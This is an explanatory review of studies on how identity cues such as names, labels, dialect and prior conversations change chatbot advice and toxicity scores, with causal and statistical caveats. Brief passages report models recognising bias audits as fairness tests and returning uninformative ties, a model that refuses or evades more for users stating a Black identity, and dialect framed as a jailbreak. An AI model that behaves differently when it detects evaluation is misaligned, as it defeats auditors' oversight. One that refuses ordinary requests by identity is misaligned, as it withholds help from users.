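After 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to rerun the old scores. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access in February 2026 and isn't offering direct help with moving to another tool. A researcher who repeats the 2023 ChatGPT study in 2027 will need a different classifier as well as a newer model, and a lower toxicity score could come from either change. To separate the two, the researcher would have to run the old replies through the new classifier, which is possible only if somebody has kept the replies as well as their scores.

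Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. Other researchers can run the same texts through a new classifier and see where its scores differ from Perspective's, for instance on African American English. The archive can't provide Perspective scores for new chatbot replies.

None of the obvious replacements solves the problem of dialect or of unannounced changes. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's intent. The model name for OpenAI's free moderation service always points to the latest version, so its scores can also change without notice. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human ratings where possible, or open classifiers whose version and settings researchers can record. For LLM judges, they want researchers to publish the full instructions.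 That would let others repeat the scoring, but a judge with a fixed bias against AAE would make the same mistake each time.

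## Do other signals of the same identity give the same result?

A chatbot can learn that a user is Black from the user's name, a direct statement, writing in African American English (AAE), or clues in earlier messages. If a name changes the chatbot's answers because it signals race, the other cues should change them in much the same way. If they don't, the results of an experiment with names may not hold for race in general.

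### Fourteen million requests for advice

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.2, a leading OpenAI model from December 2025, and two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Users in the prompts asked whether they should see a doctor, whether someone was breaking the law, or what salary to ask for. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The researchers added four kinds of cue to these requests to make 14.8 million prompts.

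| Cue | How it reached the model |
|---|---|
| Name | A stored note that the user's name is, for example, Tyrone |
| Label | A stored note that the user is, for example, a Black male |
| Dialect | The request itself, translated into AAE |
| Earlier conversation | A real person's exchange with a chatbot, placed before the request |

The names came from three lists, each with 50 names for every combination of race (Black or White) and gender. GPT-5 nano translated the requests into African American English (AAE). The researchers had built the requests from 546 phrases. A native speaker checked every phrase, and only two needed correcting.

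In every case, the identity was the user's, and the model could reply only with "yes", "no" or a number. The experiment therefore can't show whether a chatbot is rude to a user named Tyrone, or how it would speak if asked to play him.

### How the correlations work

To compare two cues, Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each one changed the answer to every request, subtracting the average answer without any cue from the average answer with the cue. They then calculated how closely the two sets of changes matched.

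In this invented example, four people ask a model whether to see a doctor. The second column shows how often the model says yes without a cue, and the columns after it show the change in percentage points when a cue is added.

| Request | "Yes" without a cue | Names, list A | Names, list B | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tremors | 20% | +10 | +11 | −5 |
| Headache | 45% | −5 | −4 | −10 |
| Bruising | 60% | 0 | 0 | +5 |
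| Weight loss | 80% | +15 | +14 | +10 |

The average change is 5 points for list A and 0 for AAE. Relative to those averages, the changes are 5, −10, −5 and 10 for list A and −5, −10, 5 and 10 for AAE. Multiplying them request by request and adding up the results gives −25 + 100 − 25 + 100 = 150. The squares of each set add up to 250, so the correlation is

150 / √(250 × 250) = 0.6.

The same calculation gives a correlation of almost exactly 1 for the two lists of names. A high correlation means that two cues affect the same requests in the same direction. Their average effects can still differ in size, because the calculation removes the averages.

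These are the real results, averaged over tasks and models.

| Cues compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from two different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from two datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| AAE and other cues | 0.49 |

The 0.99 doesn't show that all three lists signal race equally well, because Black-coded and White-coded names also had a correlation of about 0.99 with each other. Most of the names' effect must therefore have come from something they all share, such as the stored note itself. The labels came in the same kind of note, which probably accounts for some of the 0.84. Across all cues, the correlation was 0.98 between Black and White users with the same cue, but only 0.66 between users of the same race with different cues.

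The low figure for AAE may be partly due to chance. For each request, the researchers could average the answers over 100 Black-coded names, but they had only one AAE version, which they ran three times on the small models and once on GPT-5.2. With so few runs, random variation in the answers would weaken any match with the other cues. There is also good reason to expect a real difference, because dialect changes the wording of the request and a note about the user doesn't.

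### A gap that changes direction

The gap between groups matters more than the correlations for judging whether a chatbot is biased. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so 1 means no gap and 0.95 means the Black users' average was 5% lower. For dialect, they compared AAE with standard English, which isn't a specifically White way of writing. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios that any cue produced.

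| Task | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.993 to 1.077 | 0.983 to 1.025 | 1.001 to 1.075 |
| Legal advice | 0.959 to 1.024 | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.984 to 1.063 |
| Salary | 0.999 to 1.018 | 0.994 to 1.015 | 0.920 to 1.006 |

The direction of the racial gap changed with the cue in eight of the nine combinations of task and model, all except OLMo's healthcare advice. The direction of the gender gap also changed in eight of the nine.

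Some of these reversals are substantial. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, one cue made a favourable answer about 4% less likely for Black users, and another made it about 2% more likely. Others are reversals only in a technical sense. The researchers counted a reversal whenever two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 and their margins of error didn't overlap, even if one ratio was almost exactly 1. LLaMA's legal advice counted as a reversal even though its highest ratio rounds to 1.000.

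Names produced little or no average gap between Black and White users, as in the earlier test of ChatGPT by Eloundou and colleagues, but dialect and labels often did. A company that tested GPT-5.2 only with names could therefore conclude that race made no difference to the model's advice, even though a test using African American English could lead to the opposite conclusion.

Tonneau and colleagues estimate that an experiment with a single cue would give a different result from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender. Results from names rarely differed from the majority, partly because each of the three name lists counted as a separate cue. There were at most eight cues for each task and model, so names made up a large share of the cues that determined the majority.

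### Did the models recognise the names as Black?

Tonneau and colleagues also gave the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| Names such as Jamarcus and Shameka | 35.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
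| Names such as Percy and Bessie | 11.9% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Names such as Lamar and Yvonne | 8.6% | 4.7% | 0% |
| AAE | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.2% | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% |

Even with the most distinctive names, GPT-5.2 identified only about a third of the users as Black. This low rate also helps explain the correlation of 0.99. GPT-5.2 recognised the names on one list about four times as often as those on another, so if the names had worked mainly by revealing race, the lists' effects on the answers should have differed more.

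These figures probably understate how much the models can infer from names. The prompt listed "linguistic patterns, cultural references, health concerns, phrasing, and implied background" as the cues to use and didn't mention the name. The models also had only a first name. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, asked a much more direct question, giving models the full names and counties of real voters and a list of racial categories. Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified about 82% of Black voters in Florida and 80% in North Carolina, compared with 72% and 68% for GPT-4o. A model can evidently infer race from many names when asked, but it may not do so while answering a question about weight loss.

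### Intended race and inferred race

Tonneau and colleagues then compared how well the race a cue was meant to signal and the race the model inferred predicted the models' answers. Where inferred race had a statistically significant effect, it was always larger than the effect of intended race. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, users the model inferred to be Black got recommendations $1,239 higher than users it inferred to be White, while the difference by intended race was $238.

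Unrecognised cues can explain this pattern. Suppose a model adds $1,000 to the salary whenever it takes the user to be Black, but does so for only 10% of Black-coded names and for no White-coded ones. The average gap between the two sets of names is then

0.10 × $1,000 = $100.

The other 90% of the Black-coded names get the same advice as the White-coded ones, which lowers the average effect. An experimenter who compares names by intended race will therefore find a small gap even if the model's advice changes a lot whenever it identifies a user as Black.

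But the result doesn't prove that inferring a race caused the different answers. GPT-5.2 hardly ever missed a label, and judging by the published sample sizes, roughly three quarters of the prompts it classified as Black contained one. The calculation adjusted for reading difficulty but not for the kind of cue, so some of the $1,239 may come from stating a race outright. Inferred race also had no significant effect on GPT-5.2's medical or legal advice. A further check of the salary result gave a similar estimate, but it was no longer statistically significant.

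A cue can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't infer the user's race from it. OLMo never classified a user as Black because of AAE, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower when the request was in AAE. It may have reacted to the informal grammar itself. People who write that way would still get worse advice, but making the model ignore race might not fix the problem.

Conversely, a model may be able to recognise a group without treating it differently. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected internal features of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. This reduced its racial and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising the groups that names suggest.

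### Six cues and seven models

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more models and a wider range of tasks in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026). They collected about 10.5 million responses from seven models, including Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o mini. They signalled identity through names and labels, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and through earlier conversations written by either people or a language model. They didn't test dialect.

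Weeber and colleagues found much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they correlated the answers themselves, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes that cues made. Any sensible model will answer yes more often to someone with alarming symptoms than to someone with a mild headache, whatever the cue, and this alone makes the answers correlate. In the invented example above, the changes for list A and AAE correlate at 0.6, but the resulting shares of "yes" answers correlate at 0.97.

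The two studies agree more closely on differences between groups. Weeber and colleagues looked for significant differences by race, gender and age on eight tasks, for a total of 24 combinations.

| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation with a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Label in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

Here too, names had hardly any effect and labels had a large one. On two tasks, judging who was at fault in a personal dispute and writing about political issues, labels also reversed the difference between Black and White users that earlier conversations usually produced. The two studies are not fully independent, because they took advice questions and conversations from the same collections and both tested LLaMA 3.1 8B.

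A user who writes "I am Black" before asking about a rash may also seem to want an answer that takes race into account. Weeber and colleagues suggest this as one reason labels in the user's message had such a strong effect. If they are right, labels exaggerate how differently a chatbot treats people who never mention their race. Lutz and colleagues found that names also had weaker effects than labels when the model spoke as the person. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), where the person was under discussion, most models showed less net bias in moral decisions about people with culturally associated names than about people identified by labels.

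Only the political writing task had free-text replies, which a language model rated for their stance on the issue. Weeber and colleagues didn't measure whether any reply was hostile or warm.

### What an earlier conversation tells a model

Earlier conversations are the most realistic of these cues, because any chatbot that remembers its users will have them. But they seem to reveal very little about race. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, thousands of real conversations and asked it to guess seven characteristics of each user. For all but two of them, gender and English proficiency, it did no better than always guessing the most common group.

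The researchers also tested how the conversations affected advice from three smaller models. When the salaries the models recommended differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation, such as a job search or a holiday, predicted the advice better than the user's characteristics did.

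A racial gap can still arise this way if Black and White users tend to discuss different topics. That would be a real difference in service, but there is no reason to expect a name to reproduce it, because a name doesn't determine the topic.

### Dialect compared with a stated identity

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías compared how stating an identity and writing in a dialect affect models' one-sentence replies. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B about 2,200 unfinished sentences on sensitive subjects, such as criticisms of anarchism, and asked for a short response. The user either claimed an identity, such as being a Black man and a sales executive, or gave the instruction in African American English or Singaporean English without stating an identity.

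Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be White, although the two prompts differed by a single word. Haq and Saldías attribute this to safety training that reacts to words for racial groups. They also conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards.

The paper's own counts cast doubt on both explanations. Only 38 of the 1,743 replies counted as refusals were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is an understandable response to half a sentence. Gemma evaded 630 requests from the user who claimed to be Black, 116 written in AAE, and 95 in standard English with no stated identity. Using AAE therefore avoided the increase in evasions that came with stating an identity, but it didn't make Gemma more compliant than standard English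 did.

The experiment also measured something closer to tone, namely how negatively a reply portrayed its subject compared with the Wikipedia text the sentence came from. Users who claimed to be Black got slightly less negative replies than those who claimed to be White, by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies to AAE were 0.006 more negative than replies to standard English. Both differences are tiny, and the AAE result is based on a single instruction beginning with "Yo", which the researchers wrote with the help of a language model.

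No prompt combined AAE with a stated identity, so the experiment can't show whether Gemma's answers to users who write in AAE would change if those users also stated their race.

### Writing style crossed with names

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, combined two gender cues, writing style and name. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct. They then added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name, so each style appeared with both kinds of name.

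The style of the request affected the reply, but the name had virtually no effect on its length, complexity or wording. Requests in the style associated with women led to plainer, less formal replies, whichever name came at the end. The politeness of the replies didn't change significantly with style, even though the requests differed greatly in politeness.

Van Koevering and Field looked for an explanation in the internal activity of a small Llama model. From that activity, a simple classifier could identify the style of the request 98.8% of the time and the gender of the name 71.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The activity therefore contained some information about the name's gender, but the name made no visible difference to the replies in the main test.

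The researchers suggest that models may use style as a stand-in for gender. Their evidence is thin, because the classifier could detect style equally well with either kind of name, which suggests that the model represents style and gender separately. Some of the effect also has a simpler explanation. When a user wrote "Let's compose an email together", the chatbot said it would be happy to help and then offered a draft. That reply is less formal than an email alone, but it is a reasonable answer to an invitation to work together.

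This is one of the few experiments of its kind with free text, so it bears more directly on tone than the yes-or-no studies. It covers only gender, and the models, such as GPT-4 and Gemma 2, are old. The name also belonged to someone signing a letter, and a name may affect a chatbot's output more when the chatbot is told to speak as that person.

### Should researchers replace names with other cues?

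Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ImplicitBBQ* that names are a poor way to test for hidden bias. They say names can't reliably signal age or social class, and even the gender or religion a name signals can depend on the place. Jean, for example, is a woman's name in English and a man's in French. They also raise the familiar objections that a name suggests several characteristics at once and that researchers often don't check what people infer from it.

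The researchers propose describing something a person does or has instead of using a name. For example, a prompt might mention that someone prays five times a day rather than call them Mohammed. The researchers collected 140 such cues, asked 110 people which group, if any, each one brought to mind, and kept the 60 on which people substantially agreed.

These cues appeared in questions about two people where the correct answer was that nobody could tell. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every answer follows a stereotype, eight open models averaged 0.05 when the prompt stated the group and 0.31 when it only described a characteristic. Three commercial models scored 0.10 or below with the descriptions.

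The open models' results are good evidence that a model can pass a test with labels and fail one with subtler cues. They don't show that descriptions work better than names, because some of the prompts that stated the group also used names, and the researchers didn't score those separately. Descriptions can also carry extra information. For example, one cue for poverty is that a person is homeless, which suggests much more than a low income.

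Vedula and colleagues also looked for racial cues, such as blue eyes for a White person, but people didn't agree strongly enough on any of them. The researchers had to leave race out, so their method doesn't yet offer a replacement for names like Lakisha and Emily.

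## How can one tell whether the name caused the difference?

Researchers still usually use names to signal race in these experiments. Suppose a chatbot's replies score higher for toxicity under names like Lakisha than under names like Emily. People draw four different conclusions from such a result, but matched prompts directly support only one.

| Claim | What it needs besides matched prompts |
|---|---|
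| The name changed the output | Enough replies to rule out chance |
| The race or gender it signals changed the output | Many names for each group, evidence that the model links them to the group, and a way to rule out rarity, fame and so on |
| The output became more hostile | A check that the scores reflect hostility and not dialect or style |
| The model is biased in general | Similar results with other tasks, question formats and cues |

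If a chatbot answers the same request 500 times under the name Lakisha Booker and 500 times under the name Emily Schroeder, and the scores reliably differ, the name must have caused the difference, because nothing else in the prompt changed. This conclusion doesn't depend on any theory of race or of how the model works.

Attributing a difference to the name depends on the prompts being otherwise identical. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tests how models treat company founders, signals gender with both a first name and matching pronouns, so a difference between men and women in that test can't be attributed to the name alone.

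In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found a less obvious mismatch in their own experiment. They had five current models judge job applications under different names, then repeated part of the test with reworded instructions. In that part of the test, the Black-coded and White-coded names were on different applications. The rewording seemed to bias the models against Black-coded names, with a raw difference of −0.32, but the effect shrank to −0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications.

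### From a name to the race it signals

To conclude that race made the difference, researchers have to assume that the name affects the output only through race, which statisticians call excludability. *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* gives an example from politics. Black and Latino Americans are more likely than White Americans to vote Democratic, so a politician who ignores a letter from someone with a Black-coded name may be reacting to the writer's presumed party.

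The problem is common in experiments that use text. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023) looked at 29 survey experiments and found that in about two thirds of them, the feature the researchers were studying could be confounded with one they hadn't measured.

One way to test the assumption is to make a change that signals no race. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) did this with ColBERTv2, a search model that scores a document by finding its best match for each piece of the query and adding up the matches. Kong gave it the query "Who is an experienced doctor?" and two professional profiles that were identical except for the names Neha and Jasmine. Neha's profile scored 0.250 lower.

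Because the total score is a sum of scores for each word, Kong could subtract one profile's score from the other's word by word. The word "doctor" favoured Neha by 0.011, while "who" counted against her by 0.030. The method shows where in the calculation the scores diverge, but not why. Over 55,440 name swaps, the scores for short grammatical words and the question mark changed 1.44 times as much as those for "experienced" and the names of professions.

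This pattern also appeared when the replacement name didn't signal race. In a smaller test, the ratio was 1.39 for swaps between real names such as Emily and Lakisha, and 1.59 when Kong replaced Emily with invented strings such as Zephyrox. The invented strings changed the total score by 13.7% on average, compared with 11.4% for the real names. With only five pairs of each kind, Kong couldn't tell which effect was larger. An invented string also removes a recognisable name, so the comparison isn't perfectly neutral. Still, a strong reaction to a changed name is weak evidence of a reaction to race.

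Kong also tried to predict how each name would affect the grammatical words, using the results for the other 59 names. Race and gender labels explained about 11% of the variation, short sequences of letters explained 13%, and the two together explained 19%. Spelling and race are correlated in names, so these figures can't separate their effects.

The word-by-word subtraction doesn't work for a chatbot, because its reply isn't a sum of matches. But a researcher could easily add invented names to a persona experiment. If a chatbot were equally toxic when speaking as Quorveline Baker and as Lakisha Baker, the name's unfamiliarity would be a more likely explanation than race.

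### Can race be a cause at all?

Some scholars doubt that any experiment can measure the effect of race. The statistician Paul Holland's slogan was "No causation without manipulation", and nobody can assign people a race at random. Race also affects people's lives from birth, so almost anything a researcher holds constant, such as education, may partly result from race.

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) propose treating race as a collection of separable elements, including name, dialect and neighbourhood. An experimenter can change one of these elements, though not the whole collection. The proposal's main strength is that it replaces an unanswerable question with one researchers can test. In the lecture *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) add that many of these elements can still change later in life, which partly solves the problem that everything else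 comes after race.

Sen and Wasow also point out that experimenters control the signal they send but not what the recipient perceives. This distinction is useful for studying chatbots because GPT-5.2 usually failed to classify users with Black-coded names as Black. Their view of race as a bundle of elements could also explain why names, labels and dialect produce different results, since each is a different element.

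Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that no experiment can change race and leave everything else the same. In the 1984 television sketch her title refers to, the Black comedian Eddie Murphy puts on make-up to pass as a White man. A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without asking for identification. The sketch looks like an experiment that changes only his apparent race.

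Kohler-Hausmann agrees that such a result can be evidence of discrimination. She denies that it isolates race, because she sees race as a system of social meanings that affects how people interpret everything else about a person. An employer who knows that segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools may read the same high school diploma differently on two résumés. Similarly, a man and a woman who apply for a job in identical skirts differ in more than their sex.

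She makes the same objection to the bundle of sticks. The metaphor suggests that each stick keeps its effect when moved separately, but a name like Lakisha signals something only because of the system of racial meanings around it. In her view, unequal treatment counts as discrimination because of a moral judgement about what people are owed, given what race is in their society. Overcharging customers with freckles would be odd, but not wrong in the same way.

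Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, disagrees with both sides. He argues that a name is a signal of race and not a part of it, and compares it to the label on a painting. A researcher can change the label and see what buyers offer, even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original. The test works even though the value of authenticity is a social convention. Treating names as signals also explains why Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names associated with race instead of changing names arbitrarily.

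Weinberger accepts that a test like this can't explain why racial discrimination is wrong. But he thinks it is hard to do without one, because an applicant who would have been rejected whatever their race has a much weaker claim to have suffered racial discrimination. This seems right, and is a good reason to keep running name experiments even if Kohler-Hausmann is correct about what race is.

Another reply, from *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), is that race can be a cause even though it consists of many smaller features and changing race always means changing some of them. The paper compares this to a bird trained to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson and also because it is red, and the two explanations are compatible. The researcher has to specify which features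 make up race and which are separate from it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) ask for much the same thing in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They say they don't consider tests of discrimination impossible, but they object that researchers often adjust for a feature such as income without saying whether they regard it as part of perceiving race. If reading a Black-coded name includes assuming a lower income, income is not a confound, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect. A researcher may still have a good moral reason to compare people with equal incomes, but should state that reason and not present the adjustment as purely technical.

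In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hardly anyone would say that the number of tokens in a name is part of race, so researchers can safely treat it as a confound. It is much harder to decide whether social class is a confound or part of race.

### One toxicity gap, worked through

Suppose a researcher chooses ten Black-coded and ten White-coded women's names and gives a chatbot the same 100 requests under each name, for 1,000 requests per group. Some of the requests invite insults, and the chatbot refuses some of them. A reply counts as toxic if its toxicity score is above 0.5.

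| What the researcher compares | Black-coded names | White-coded names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic share of answers only | 160 of 800 (20%) | 90 of 600 (15%) | 5 points |
| Toxic share of all requests | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 7 points |
| The same, with replies rewritten in standard English | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 4 points |
| The same, with new names matched on frequency and tokens | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 2 points |

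The chatbot refused 400 requests under the White-coded names but only 200 under the Black-coded ones. Refusal is a mediator, because the name can affect toxicity by changing whether the chatbot refuses. Analyzing only the answered requests removes that part of the name's effect. It can also make the requests differ between the two groups of names, since the chatbot may have refused the nastiest ones more often under the White-coded names, leaving a milder set there. Counting refusals as non-toxic replies fixes both problems and widens the toxicity gap from 5 points to 7.

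The classifier marked 30 harmless replies in African American English (AAE) as toxic. Rewriting all the replies in standard English before scoring them reduces the gap from 7 points to 4. Dialect is also a mediator, so the 7-point gap still measures how much the names raised the toxicity scores, but 4 points is a better estimate of how much more hostile the replies were.

A language model may soften an insult when it rewrites a reply in another dialect. Comparing a sample of replies before and after rewriting can help catch this. A chatbot that imitates AAE badly may also offend users without being hostile, and the 4-point figure doesn't include that harm.

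The original Black-coded names were rarer than the White-coded names and split into more tokens, so the researcher repeats the test with 20 new names matched on both properties. The rate falls by a point for the Black-coded names, which are now more common, and rises by a point for the White-coded names, which are now rarer. Matching the names removes a confound, so the remaining 2-point gap is closer to the effect of race.

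A researcher could also match the names but leave the dialect in. If dialect added the same 3 points as before, the gap would be 5 points. This estimates the effect of race on the toxicity score, including any part caused by the classifier's mistakes. A company that only wants to know how its chatbot portrays people called Lakisha should leave the names unmatched and keep what they suggest about class.

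Matching on class might reduce the gap further, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask whether that would control for a confound or a mediator.

### Why many replies don't make up for few names

The last gap in the example might be due to chance, even though it comes from 2,000 requests. Names differ from one another within a group, and a different list of ten could give a different result. Suppose there are k names in each group and n replies for each name. The standard error, which measures how far the result typically lands from the gap across all names of these kinds, is then

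√(2 × (σ²ₙₐₘₑ / k + σ²ᵣₑₚₗᵧ / (k × n))).

Here σₙₐₘₑ is how much the names in a group typically differ in their true rates of toxicity, and σᵣₑₚₗᵧ is how much single replies under the same name vary. Collecting more replies for each name shrinks only the second term, so the researcher has to add names to shrink the first.

We assume that names typically differ by 4 points and single replies by 30. The second figure is about right for an outcome that occurs 10% of the time.

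| Names per group | Replies per name | Total replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.2 points |
| 40 | 100 | 8,000 | 1.1 points |

Ten names with 2,000 replies give a more precise answer than three names with 60,000. In the worked example, the 7-point gap is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 2-point gap is less than one standard error, so it could be chance. The fall from 4 points to 2 could also be chance, since it came from changing the names. The fall from 7 to 4 is more reliable because it came from rescoring the same replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gap, the researcher would need about 100 names in each group, with 100 replies per name.

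Treating every reply as independent hides the variation between names. With three names in each group and 60,000 replies, it gives a standard error of 0.24 points, so a 2-point gap looks conclusive even though chance could easily produce it. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe the same mistake in psychology, where researchers show people photographs of faces from two racial groups and average over the faces. They recommend mixed models, which estimate how much the faces vary as well as how much the participants do. In a chatbot study, the names play the role of the faces. Kong likewise warns that the 55,440 swaps are not independent samples, since they reuse 60 names and 14 profiles.

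A small list of names can even make a statistically significant result impossible. *Auditing a Moving Target* uses three women's and three men's names for each of six origins, and acknowledges that this is few. Suppose a researcher compares the women's names from two of these groups by shuffling the group labels to see how often chance produces as large a gap. There are only 20 ways to divide six names into two sets of three. Even if all three names in one group scored higher than all three in the other, the two-sided probability would be 2/20, or 10%, however many replies the researcher collected.

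Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that researchers often need only five to ten items, such as names, if they choose them to rule out other explanations and show the result for each one. He reanalysed an experiment in which students chose partners from photographs of people in expansive or constrained poses. On average, the pose made almost no difference to how often they chose Black partners (23% and 22%). But they chose one man 47% of the time in a constrained pose and 13% in an expansive one, and about half of the individual results were statistically significant.

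The advice to look at each item applies to names too, as the case of the name Prince in the BlenderBot study shows. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, also stress that using too few items can undermine what an experiment measures as well as how widely the result applies. With only one name in each group, an experiment can't separate an effect of race from an effect of a particular name, such as Lakisha.

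Five to ten names seem too few for a conclusion about Black-coded names in general, given how much individual names can vary. Researchers can easily add names to a chatbot experiment, so they can choose them carefully, use dozens and plot the result for each. They can also drop each name in turn to see whether the result changes, as Morla and colleagues did. That check won't catch a problem with a surname that a whole group shares.

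### From one test to a claim about the model

A toxicity gap that remains after all these checks still comes from one kind of request. Vohra and Ravikiran tested how far such results generalise, on models including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If that pattern held generally, a researcher could reach either conclusion by choosing the format.

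Vohra and Ravikiran sent models 40,726 requests about hiring, loans and emergency medical care, using 40 full names. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the hiring ratings, Black-coded names had an advantage of 0.047 points, about half the advantage in the charity study.

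The format affected what the test could detect. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them as equal every time. When the models were asked afterwards what such a request was for, their answers usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. That doesn't prove they were hiding a preference, since they also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby. But a test that always produces ties can't show whether a preference exists. When the applications also differed in quality, the models stopped giving ties, and only 2% of their answers mentioned a fairness test.

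Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places in the rankings, which was more than any difference between race or gender groups, though not by a statistically reliable margin.

These results don't show that the models are unbiased in general, because the models gave only numbers and decisions, and names were the only cue. Tonneau and colleagues found that changing the cue often reversed a racial gap. For the same reason, a toxicity gap in one persona experiment supports a claim about bias only for that model, those instructions and that kind of request.

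Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether their analysis could detect a known bias by planting artificial gaps in the medical rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but they measured one of 0.10 as 0.08 with a margin of error that included zero, so the study could have missed a small bias. Researchers could test a toxicity analysis the same way by adding a mild insult to 5% of the replies under one set of names and checking whether the analysis detects it.
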